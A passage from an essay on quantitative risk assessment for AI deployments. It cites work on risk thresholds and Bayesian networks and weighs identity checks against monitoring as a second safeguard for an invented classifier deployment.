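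Another reply is that an imprecise number can still be useful. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that developers should set quantitative limits on risk and state the uncertainty, since otherwise nobody can tell when a model is getting close to the limit. They propose Bayesian networks because these let analysts combine different kinds of evidence and update the result as more arrives. The result still depends on guesses, but a critic can see which one to challenge. A critic of the eHealth recommendation, for example, could argue about whether the dependency is above or below 0.256.

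In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) recommends a compromise in which managers use their own judgement to review the results of simple quantitative models. For the invented deployment, an analyst could tell the managers that the classifier needs a second safeguard unless its effect is above 0.84. The analyst could add that identity checks and monitoring would be almost equally good second safeguards, with average costs only $25,000 a year apart. The managers could then choose between them for reasons outside the model, such as how many reviewers they can hire or how much their customers would mind showing identification.
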